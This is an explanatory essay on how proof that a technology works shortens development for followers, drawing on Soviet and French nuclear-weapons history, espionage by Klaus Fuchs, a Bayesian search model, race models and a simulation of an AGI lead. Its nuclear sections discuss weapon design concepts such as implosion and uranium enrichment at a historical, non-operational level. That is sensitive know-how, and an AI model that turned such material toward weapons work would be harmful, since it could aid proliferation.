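# How proof that a technology works shortens development for followers

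## What a first success can pass on to followers

After one group has made a technology work, other groups often build the same kind of thing sooner or for less money. This has happened with weapons, aircraft, drugs and software. The first group to succeed is the first mover, and any group that later builds the same kind of thing is a follower. Followers clearly gain something by coming second, but how much they gain, and from what, is harder to establish. Several kinds of help tend to arrive together, and nobody can observe the same follower doing the same job both with and without that help.

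Some of the best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons, and two of them seem to contradict each other. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States tested the first one in July 1945. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but took another eight and a half years to test a hydrogen bomb, longer than the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or China took between the same two steps. Yet according to Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapons-design centre at Limeil, outside Paris, from 1962 to 1966, the French had advantages that the Americans of 1948 lacked. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked, and they had powerful American-built computers of a kind that nobody had in the 1940s.

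### Fission bombs, hydrogen bombs and where the work lies

An atomic bomb, or fission bomb, gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses fission to start fusion, in which light nuclei join to form a heavier one, and releases much more energy (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). A country therefore has to master the fission bomb first. Ordinary uranium can't be used in a bomb and plutonium hardly exists in nature, so very large plants have to make the material, and those plants take most of the effort. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the American wartime program that built the first bombs at just under $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. From figures like these, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that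 about 80% of the money went to producing the material and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. His blog, Restricted Data (2013), also charts the workforce, of which Los Alamos made up a very small share, with a couple of thousand people at most. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

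Wellerstein uses the same reasoning to explain why Germany never came near a bomb during the war. German physicists were wrong on several points but not hopelessly behind, but Germany never moved from laboratory understanding to industrial production. On this view, help with the idea shortens only the small part of the job that depends on it.

Spending is an imperfect guide to time, though, because the American plants and the design laboratory worked in parallel, and a cheap step can hold up an expensive one. In France the order of difficulty seems to have reversed with the hydrogen bomb. The country already had plants and fission bombs, and Billaud judged that the obstacle was conceptual, so better computer programs would not remove it. The importance of knowledge can therefore differ a good deal from one stage of a technology to the next.

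### The four channels

A follower can get four things from a first mover: the news that the technology works, written knowledge, the object itself, and people who know the work.

News that a technology works contains the least information of these and spreads most easily. On the evening of 6 August 1945, the German physicists whom the British had interned in a country house learned of the atomic bomb from the BBC. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, doubted the six o'clock bulletin, but the group had accepted the news by the nine o'clock one, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018. They had no drawings, data or visitors to learn from. The demonstration effect is the change in a follower's effort or speed that comes from such news alone. Michael Aaron Dennis observes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation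 of WMD* that the Americans did not know whether a bomb was possible until their first test, but every later builder has known that it was.

Explicit knowledge is whatever a person can write down and copy, such as designs, measurements, instructions and computer code. Some of it is public, like the paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee scientist in Britain, published in an academic journal in 1940, which two Soviet physicists drew on heavily. Other explicit knowledge is stolen, and the standard example is the American documents that Soviet spies obtained during the war.

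Third, a follower may get the object itself and reverse-engineer it, which means working out from it how to make another. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Soviet Union promised China a sample nuclear bomb, along with information about bombs, in an agreement between the two countries. An object settles many questions that a document might leave open, because its dimensions and materials are the right answers, but it may not reveal the steps its makers took to find them. A machine is also of little use to an owner who lacks the skill to run it. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated the complete weapons-production system that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised the country.

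That skill travels mostly with people. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams." The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis gives an example from the 1930s. The physicist Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers on the cyclotron, its particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often failed without help from one of Lawrence's students, and when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure of getting one.

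The boundary between written and tacit knowledge is less firm than the two definitions suggest. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about the machines they were building but still lost a number of them, and probably some weeks, to a fault in how technicians put them together. Once the engineers had found the remedy, they could have written it in one sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi's fuller definition of tacit knowledge, which Carrigan quotes, covers both knowledge that people have not put into words and knowledge that they perhaps cannot. A follower could learn the first kind from a letter but would need practice or a teacher to learn the second.

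Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. In the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and training on it is enough. A late follower may therefore be able to buy equipment that replaces a skill an early follower had to hire or learn.

Followers usually learn through several of these channels at once. An object proves that the technology works and also shows how, and an experienced recruit may bring documents. A document can also convey that the technology works, if its reader believes it. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years, but Moscow did not act on it. The German army was close to the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police,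 suspected a trap. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov read the same report a year later, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

One source can also help two followers in different ways. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, later worked on the British bomb. Dennis points out that Britain had Fuchs in person while the Soviet Union had only what he wrote down, and that both countries ran into trouble when they tried to reproduce the American device. The two countries differed in so many other ways that this comparison cannot show how much Fuchs's presence helped.

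### What moves the dates without being knowledge

Dennis's list of what a country needs to build a bomb, which he calls incomplete, includes money, processing plants, physicists, chemists, materials specialists, and institutions able to run large-scale construction. A follower with plenty of these resources and no help from the first mover may finish sooner than a poorer one with a great deal of help. Holloway cites official figures showing that over 600,000 people worked in some capacity on the Soviet program in 1951, including some 300,000 looking for or mining uranium and over 200,000 in construction.

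The supply of a raw material can change how long a follower takes, as uranium did for the Soviet bomb program. Kurchatov's laboratory had about seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Soviet search teams then brought some 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds out of occupied Germany. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, thinks this may have been the most important factor in speeding up the program, and gives a secondhand report of Kurchatov's estimate that it saved a year. Holloway reports the estimate more narrowly, as a year saved on the first experimental reactor. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, describes how a uranium shortage still stalled the work in the first years after the war, until large deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany relieved it. The German uranium gave Soviet physicists no new knowledge, yet a year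 is the same order of saving that people commonly attribute to espionage.

General scientific progress helps followers even if the first mover reveals nothing. The French computers are an example. A program that starts twenty years after the first success has better instruments and better-trained graduates, and it would have had them without the first mover.

Political priority is the hardest of these factors to separate from the news, because the news can change it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small research effort into a crash program. Hiroshima had shown both that a bomb was possible and that a rival had one, and a government might act on the second fact even if its scientists had never doubted the first. The Soviet hydrogen bomb program is close to a test of whether a rival's plans can raise political priority without proof that the technology works.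 In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists advised Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably feasible, but he did nothing because he was preoccupied with the fission bomb. In early 1950 President Truman publicly announced that the United States would go ahead with a hydrogen bomb, and within weeks Stalin had signed decrees for a Soviet one. No hydrogen bomb existed anywhere at the time, so the announcement could not have proved that one would work. The Soviets had built their fission bomb by then, which weakens this inference a little, but Beria's covering letter gave the enemy's plans as the reason for the decrees.

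The French defence ministry refused to pay for hydrogen-bomb studies until 1966. President de Gaulle accepted the delay calmly until he saw that China was likely to build a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968 at the latest.

### Lag and time saved

The lag is the time between the first mover's success and the follower's, so it can be calculated from two dates. The time saved is how much longer the follower would have taken without the help, which nobody can observe. Two followers could both succeed five years after the first mover and yet have saved very different amounts of time.

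| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work | at the first mover's success | four years before it |
| Lag | 5 years | 5 years |
| Time the program took | 5 years | 9 years |
| Time it would have taken without help | 9 years | 9½ years |
| Time saved | 4 years | ½ year |

Program A started with nothing and got nearly everything from the first mover. Program B had been working in parallel, and its researchers were already convinced that the technology was possible and had solved most of their problems before any help arrived. An observer who knew only when each program succeeded would consider them equally good imitators.

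Spending makes the effect of the help even harder to estimate. Suppose that Program A's government had also tripled its budget for unrelated reasons, and that the extra money alone would have cut development from nine years to six. The help then saved one year, from six to five, and the money saved the other three. With the original budget, the same help might have saved two years, cutting development from nine years to seven. There may be no single figure for how much time the help saves, because that depends on the program's budget.

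Real programs mix the features of A and B. Physicists in several countries were following the same lines of research before anyone had a bomb, and the Soviet project began in February 1943, with about twenty physicists by the Nuclear Museum's account. The first Soviet test came six and a half years after that, and four years after the crash program began. As Dennis notes, four years is slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. The stolen plans could still have saved time, because the Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and did not know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from. Their effect should be judged against how long the same devastated country would have taken without them. Holloway thinks its physicists could have built a bomb without the plans, though more slowly.

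The French interval is also shorter if measured from de Gaulle's demand, which came about two years and seven months before the test in August 1968. That is close to the time China needed after its own first fission test. But it makes France look faster than it was, since the scientists at Limeil had been thinking about the problem for years without official support, and a tip from a foreign source helped them at the end. Counting the full eight and a half years from France's first fission test is too harsh, because the government was not trying for much of that time.

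Contemporaries who called a follower fast or slow were usually comparing it with a forecast. The Soviet test of 1949 came astonishingly early to Americans, but in Moscow it was two years late, because Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947. Historians have more evidence, but their estimates are still imprecise. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believed that stolen secrets had cut "months or even years" from the Soviet program. Saving a few months would have made little difference to a four-year effort, whereas saving two years would mean that the program would have taken six years without the spies.

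## A simple model of what the news is worth

The time that help saves a real program stays hidden, but in a simple model anyone can calculate it.

Suppose a technology is possible with probability p. If it is possible, exactly one of n equally likely routes leads to it, and testing each route takes t years. The follower tests the routes one after another until one works. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) gives a historical example. In 1880 Alphonse Laveran discovered that a parasite causes malaria, and researchers then had to find out how it passed from person to person. Soil, water and various animals were all candidates, and the available methods might have been unable to detect the parasite in any of them. Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carried it.

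If the technology is possible, the right route is equally likely to be at any point in the order of testing. The follower therefore tests (n+1)/2 routes on average, which takes t(n+1)/2 years. With p = 0.4, n = 4 and t = 2, the search lasts two, four, six or eight years with equal probability, and five years on average.

Each failure also makes the whole enterprise look less promising. If the technology is possible, the chance that the first k routes all fail is 1 − k/n, and if it is impossible they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the follower's belief after k failures is

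p(1 − k/n) / (1 − pk/n).

In the example, belief starts at 40% and falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 14% after three. The chance that the next route works rises from 10% to 11%, 12.5% and 14%, because fewer routes remain. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to a third, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to a third.

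Suppose a sponsor pays for the research and stops once belief that the technology is possible falls below 30%. This sponsor quits after two routes and four years. If the technology is possible, the right route is one of the two untested ones half the time, and the sponsor misses it.

The 30% rule is an assumption about how sponsors behave, and a fully rational sponsor would not follow it. If a 10% chance of success justified the price of the first route, a 12.5% chance justifies the same price for the third. Benkert and Letina prove more generally that a searcher who can choose among infinitely many routes of rising cost should never abandon a search that was worth starting. They contrast this with the bandit models that economists often use to study research. In a standard bandit model, a single project may be good or bad, and repeated failure eventually makes it rational to stop. Real sponsors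 may treat a whole field as one such project, even though its researchers see separate routes.

### Adding each kind of help

News that someone has succeeded sets p to 1. Failures then no longer make the follower doubt that the technology is possible, and after two failures it knows that one of the two remaining routes must work. Nobody quits, but the search still takes five years on average because the news doesn't reveal which route works. The other channels do shorten the search, and the table adds them one at a time for a technology that is in fact possible.

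| Help so far | Routes left to test | Years per route | Average search, if nobody quits | Chance that the 30% sponsor succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 5 years | 50% |
| The news | 4 | 2 | 5 years | 100% |
| The news and a hint that rules out two wrong routes | 2 | 2 | 3 years | 100% |
| The news and the full recipe | 1 | 2 | 2 years | 100% |
| The news, the recipe and a skilled person who halves the time per route | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 100% |

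How much time one kind of help saves depends on what the follower already has. The skilled person saves one year in the last row, but would save two and a half years for a follower who had only the news. Estimates of how many years a recruit or a document saved may therefore differ and all be correct, depending on which help came first.

The value of the news depends on how confident the sponsor already was that the technology could work. A sponsor who was at least 64% confident would have tested all four routes anyway, so the news would change nothing. A sponsor who was 25% confident would never have started, so the news saves however long it would have taken for something else to change their mind, which could be decades.

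Comparing only successful programs would hide this effect and could even make the news appear to slow followers down. Without the news, the 30% sponsor succeeds only when the search is short, taking two or four years, or three on average. With the news, long searches succeed too, which raises the average to five years.

The model therefore predicts that the news mainly affects whether people start, how much they spend and whether they persist, while written knowledge, objects and skilled people shorten the work itself. The news should change little in a well-funded program whose leaders were already confident. A program that had never started, or had stopped, should start or resume soon after the news but should not then finish unusually fast.

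The American bomb program loosely fits what the model says about spending. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, note that estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed to sustain a chain reaction, ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and funding rose sharply as doubts about success shrank. But this confidence came from research, not from news of anyone's success, and by then the United States was also at war.

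### Where the model is too simple

More than one route may work. If two of the four do, the average search takes only 3.3 years, so the full recipe saves 1.3 years instead of three. Each failure also lowers belief more. The first cuts it from 40% to 25%, and the 30% sponsor gives up after two years.

Followers can also test all four routes at once, which always takes two years but requires four tests, compared with an average of 2.5 when testing one by one. A sponsor who doubts that the technology works may refuse to pay for the extra tests, so the news can also shorten development by making sponsors more willing to pay. Benkert and Letina's model includes this effect. In its one-period version, the searcher tests every route that costs less than p times the value of success, so raising p from 0.4 to 1 makes it worth testing routes that cost up to two and a half times as much. In the full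 version, a searcher who keeps failing spends less and less without quitting, so the news might revive a program that had never formally ended.

Producing the material may limit how fast a program can go, as it did for fission bombs, where it took most of the money. Suppose the plants need four years whatever the design. If the sponsor builds them during the search, the whole program takes 5.5 years on average. The recipe cuts this to four years, and the skilled person then saves no more time. A cautious sponsor might wait for a working design before building the plants, and the program would then take nine years on average. If the news persuades that sponsor to build at once, it saves 3.5 years, even though the designers work no faster. In an industry like this, the news could be worth more than the recipe.

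### Rivals who learn about each other's progress

In the search model the first mover has already finished, but in a race the rivals are still working and may hear of partial successes and failures. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's intermediate success is both bad and good news for a firm. The rival is now ahead, but the project may be easier than the firm had feared. Choi sums up the firm's reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?"

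*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models a prize contest with two competitors and two stages. Nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible, but if it is, so is the second. The competitors choose how hard to work and give up when their belief that it is possible falls too low to justify the effort. The organiser can announce at once when someone completes the first stage, or keep it secret. Immediate announcements spread good news quickly, but when there is no announcement, each competitor can infer that the other hasn't succeeded either, so both lose hope sooner. For the same expected prize money, and with a final prize large enough to keep the trailing competitor working, secrecy makes it more likely that someone finishes the contest. Contests that succeed finish sooner with immediate announcements. The organiser can do better than under either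 policy by staying silent for a set time and then announcing any progress, at least if the second stage is long and success looks unlikely at the start.

The four-route example gives a similar result. Suppose two rivals both follow the 30% rule. If they divide the routes and share results, they test two routes in two years, and if both fail, belief drops to 25% and both quit. They succeed half the time. If they work in secret and pick routes at random, each tries a second route if its first fails. Together they succeed 75% of the time, but a success takes 2.8 years on average.

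Knowledge of failures can therefore end a search too early if no one has yet succeeded, but a follower who already knows that the technology works can use the first mover's list of failures to skip wrong routes. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), which reports an experiment on protecting discoveries, recommends that explorers tell one another about unsuccessful searches. However, firms may prefer to keep even their successes secret. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way.

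Emery-Xu and colleagues study how information changes the danger of a race. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a fixed research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a state's performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead matters. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

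The model covers three situations, in which neither state knows either state's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. With public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to win. In the main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Above that level, public knowledge is more dangerous.

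The model leaves out doubt about feasibility, since one of the two states always wins the race. News about a rival therefore changes only how hard each state pushes. Emery-Xu and colleagues' example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States already had a satellite program and knew that the Soviets had one, but had underestimated their progress. President Eisenhower gave the American program new priority, and it launched a satellite four months later. The program was already so far advanced that the news can hardly have mattered as proof that satellites were possible.

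### How long a leader in advanced AI stays ahead

A leader can keep its advantage even after a follower succeeds. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs after one gains an early lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task a human can. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their computing hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge help the follower catch up. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that developers can deploy it reliably, and leaves out accidents and loss of control.

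The most important number in the model is the rate at which the gap in quality grows or shrinks on its own. At −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else acts on it. A positive rate means that better AI speeds up further AI progress, so the gap widens. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, drawing this rate at random between −0.30 and 0.50 and most of the other quantities from similarly wide ranges.

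In about a fifth of the runs the two blocs converged, whatever the length of the head start. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still growing at the end, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made a hundredfold income gap more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached one rose from 46% with a three-month lead to 62% with a two-year lead. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold income gap, the gap in AI quality was self-reinforcing. Nearly all the others came from a slower loop in which income paid for hardware and the use of that hardware improved the AI.

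These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. More than 60% of the range for the self-feeding rate is positive, so most runs started with an advantage that reinforced itself. Sytsma set the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after imitation and the spread of knowledge, a fraction chosen for simplicity. If followers copied so well that the leader kept only a twentieth, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.1.

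## The Soviet bomb: what the spies saved

In the search model, news of a success mainly determines whether sponsors fund the work, while written knowledge shortens it. The Soviet bomb program helps separate these two effects because the written knowledge arrived first. Soviet agents sent home reports on British and American research for almost four years before Hiroshima, and during that time the physicists in Moscow had stolen documents but no proof that a bomb would work.

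### Stolen reports without a crash program

Soviet physicists had also done their own research. In 1939 and 1940 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations of when uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit by a neutron. Khariton and Zeldovich then calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of nuclear explosive. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that they had not published this result when Germany invaded in June 1941 and the work stopped.

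Historians disagree about how strong Soviet nuclear physics was at the start. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), which draws on Russian archives and memoirs that appeared after the Soviet collapse, describes a world-class school of nuclear physicists. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books calls Soviet nuclear physics "not very strong" and its researchers frustrated by the pace of Western discoveries. A stronger school would have needed the spies less, though it would also have made better use of their information. According to Shamberg, the prevailing opinion before the war was that practical use of nuclear energy was at least 15 to 20 years away.

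One clue reached the Soviet Union without any spy. Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on fission, and concluded that all three countries had secret weapons projects. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. The letter was not decisive, because Soviet agents were already reporting the same thing in more detail, but it shows that Western censorship of fission research was itself a clue to the secret work.

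On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered research into whether a uranium bomb was possible, and the following February the government put Kurchatov in charge of a new laboratory in Moscow. By then he had read the British report that convinced him a bomb was feasible. In a memorandum of July 1943 he reviewed 237 reports from the United States alone, including 55 on the chemistry of uranium, 29 on graphite reactors, and 29 on gaseous diffusion. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through porous barriers to concentrate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.

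Fuchs became the Soviets' most valuable source. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, records that he worked on gaseous diffusion in New York in 1944 and moved to Los Alamos that August. He had approached the Soviet embassy in London himself and refused money. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test. Other agents predicted that the test would take place on 10 July, six days before it did.

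The program remained small, however. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. In May 1945, with the war in Europe over, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people. The war explains much of this, since the country had few physicists to spare and no bomb could have been ready in time to use. But although the spies' reports had persuaded Kurchatov, he depended on Stalin and Beria for funding. Stalin had dismissed the first reports as disinformation, and Beria continued to fear a trap meant to make the country waste vast sums, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book.

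### From Hiroshima to the test

Hiroshima persuaded Soviet leaders to begin a crash program. The decree that began it put Beria in charge of a Special Committee that could give orders to any ministry, and in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Stalin had known about the American project for years, and at Potsdam in July 1945 Truman had told him of a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway thinks that the use of the bomb, and how much it destroyed, still came as a shock. The destruction of a city, unlike an intelligence report, could not be disinformation. The claim that the bomb's existence was its main secret therefore fits Stalin better than Kurchatov, although Stalin was also reacting to the threat.

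Kurchatov first needed a reactor, a structure of uranium and graphite that can sustain a controlled chain reaction and turns some of its uranium into plutonium. His experimental reactor in Moscow, which held 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite, started up on 25 December 1946. The Soviets built a much larger one near Chelyabinsk in the Urals to produce plutonium in quantity, along with a chemical plant to extract the plutonium and another plant to make it into metal parts. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on the site in 1947 and 1948.

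The production reactor started in June 1948, broke down repeatedly, and closed for major repairs from January to late March 1949. In April the metal plant sent Kurchatov its first piece of plutonium, weighing 8.7 grams. The plant finished the two halves of the bomb's core at the beginning of August, and Kurchatov's team exploded the bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August.

The Americans had taken the same steps four years earlier. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the first bomb test came two years and seven months later, in July 1945. The Soviet Union took two years and eight months between the same two events, even though it had a description of the finished bomb before it started its first reactor and the Americans had to invent theirs along the way. The Soviets worked in a ruined country with far less industry, so the comparison can't show that the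 description was useless. It does suggest that most of that time went to building plants and making plutonium, work that no document could replace.

### Where the information helped

Fuchs told Soviet physicists at least one thing they could not then have found for themselves, that plutonium from a reactor undergoes a lot of spontaneous fission. This rules out using it in the simplest kind of bomb, a gun that fires one piece of nuclear explosive into another, because stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together and the bomb would fizzle. A plutonium bomb must instead use implosion, in which ordinary explosives all around the core squeeze it very quickly. Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples on which to measure spontaneous fission, and according to Holloway the information was totally new to them. Without it they might have planned a plutonium gun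 and discovered the mistake only when they had enough plutonium to test.

Accounts differ on how much the Soviet designers learned about implosion from spies. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, testified that he had passed on sketches of the moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inward. Fuchs described the bomb's components and gave important dimensions. But Shamberg writes that the Soviet designers had no information on how to detonate the charge, and the review in The New York Review of Books credits Kurchatov's team with designing the lenses.

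The reports also helped Kurchatov choose among methods. He wrote that they let the program bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem." The Joint Committee made a similar argument. The United States had built three plants for uranium-235, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion had proved far better than the others. Fuchs had worked on that process, so the Soviets could avoid the false leads.

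In practice they narrowed their options less than this suggests. They built a diffusion plant and an electromagnetic one, worked on centrifuges, and set up a separate laboratory for reactors that used heavy water instead of graphite. Knowing the best method was also not enough to make it work. The first diffusion plant had thousands of machines linked in a chain, and when it started in 1948 they kept breaking down and the gas decomposed inside them. German specialists who inspected it said they could not help, because Germany had never had anything on that scale. The plant reached a concentration of only 75% uranium-235 when the designers needed 94%, and the electromagnetic plant had to do the remaining enrichment. Holloway says that the program got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. He thinks that with an earlier supply, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simple uranium gun, which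 would not have needed Fuchs's implosion design.

The US government made some of the same guidance public on 12 August 1945, when it released an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014), it covered the laboratories, the production sites and the basic physics of the weapon. Soviet specialists had a translation by the end of the year, and Shamberg says the Smyth Report led them to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method. The specialists suspected that the Americans had allowed its publication only because the Americans thought nobody else could build the equipment.

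In 1943 Kurchatov worked out from stolen reports that diffusion was the main American method. The Americans published this about two years later in the Smyth Report, and until then his program was far too small to build a diffusion plant. An estimate that credits espionage with all the time saved by choosing diffusion is therefore too high. This reasoning does not apply to the bomb's detailed design, which the Smyth Report did not reveal.

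Secrecy and suspicion used up some of the time that the information saved. Kurchatov feared that the reports might be forgeries meant to mislead Soviet scientists, and Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, had his group recheck Fuchs's description from the beginning. Khariton and a colleague later wrote that this took many experiments and calculations. To protect his sources, Kurchatov presented stolen ideas as suggestions at seminars, and his colleagues admired his intuition or assumed that another Soviet group had done the work. Some of the people who built the first Soviet bomb learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

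Repeating work when Kurchatov already had the answer was wasteful, but probably quicker than the original search, because he seldom sent people down a wrong path. The repetition also left the Soviet Union with designers who understood the bomb and could improve it.

### What no spy could supply

By Shamberg's account, the designers had solved all the design problems of the first bomb by January 1949, though they kept testing it until August. The plutonium for its core was not ready until the beginning of August, so a faster design team could have brought the test forward by a few weeks at most. However many months of drawing and calculation the stolen design spared, it brought the test forward only by the time the designers would have needed beyond August 1949 without it.

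A shortage of uranium in turn delayed plutonium production. In 1944 and 1945 donkeys, and sometimes camels, carried ore down from the mines in the Pamir Mountains. In April 1945 the Soviet uranium mines still had only 565 workers. Kurchatov told Stalin's Politburo that he could build a bomb in about five years if he had uranium. Control of Eastern Europe gave the program most of its supply. By 1947 eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland were yielding 209 tons of uranium a year, against 66 tons from Soviet Central Asia. In 1949 the figures were 979 and 200 tons.

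The year that Kurchatov credited to the captured German uranium cannot simply be added to any year saved by the American design, because work on plutonium and on the design ran in parallel and the bomb needed both. If plutonium was the slower of the two, time saved on it brought the test forward, but only up to the point where the design would have finished last.

The program also saved time by starting its plants before the research was finished. Kurchatov had engineers begin on the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before his experimental reactor ran. Construction of the diffusion plant started in December 1945, when the competition to design its filters had just opened. In the search model, a cautious sponsor refuses this gamble until news of a success arrives. The Americans had taken the same gamble without such news, out of fear of Germany. Soviet leaders had both fear of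 a rival and news of a success, so nobody can say how much each contributed to their decision.

### Estimates of the time saved

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave his estimate in a magazine interview in November 1950. A newspaper summarised the interview under the headline *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee's staff published their estimate five months later. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists reported a figure from unnamed estimators. Holloway's book and the Russian accounts appeared after the Soviet archives had begun to open.

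| Source of the estimate | Help counted | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | Fuchs, Greenglass and two other scientists | at least 18 months |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | all Western scientists who passed on secrets | about 2 years |
| Carnegie Quarterly on Holloway's book, 1995 | all intelligence | about 2 or 3 years (a bomb in 1951 or 1952) |
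| Russian publications cited by Shamberg, 2001 | the American design | 1 year |

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the estimators counted different help and later ones may have known the earlier figures. Only the Joint Committee gave anything like a calculation. It reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American program would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. But the Americans had plenty of uranium from the Belgian Congo, so information might have sped up their program even when it could not have sped up the Soviet one.

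The committee was also measuring the whole Soviet program as it stood in 1951. One of its four "betrayers", the reactor physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, fled east in September 1950, a year too late for what he brought with him to affect the first test. The committee counted everything he knew, whether or not he had spied before he left. The study appeared within weeks of the conviction of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, Greenglass's relatives, for conspiring to spy, when few people in Washington had reason to play down the damage.

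In Russia the argument was about who deserved credit for the bomb. After the Soviet collapse, retired intelligence officers claimed to be its true fathers. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version* in 1993 and credited the physicists. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thought the dispute reflected a larger worry that Russia might always have to borrow or steal from the West. Khariton had an obvious interest in crediting the physicists, which makes his 1992 admission that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one especially believable.

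He chose to copy as much for safety as for speed. A design that had already worked would almost certainly work again, and the scientists believed they would lose their freedom or their lives if the test failed. In 1994 he and Smirnov wrote that intelligence had helped guarantee the success of the first test. Apart from anything Beria might have done, a failure could have delayed the program by months more, and it is unclear whether the estimates include that risk.

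### The bomb the Soviets designed themselves

Soviet physicists were also developing their own design at the same time. They began experiments on it in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 four of them reported that it was clearly better than the American one. They tested it in 1951. According to Khariton and Smirnov, it weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

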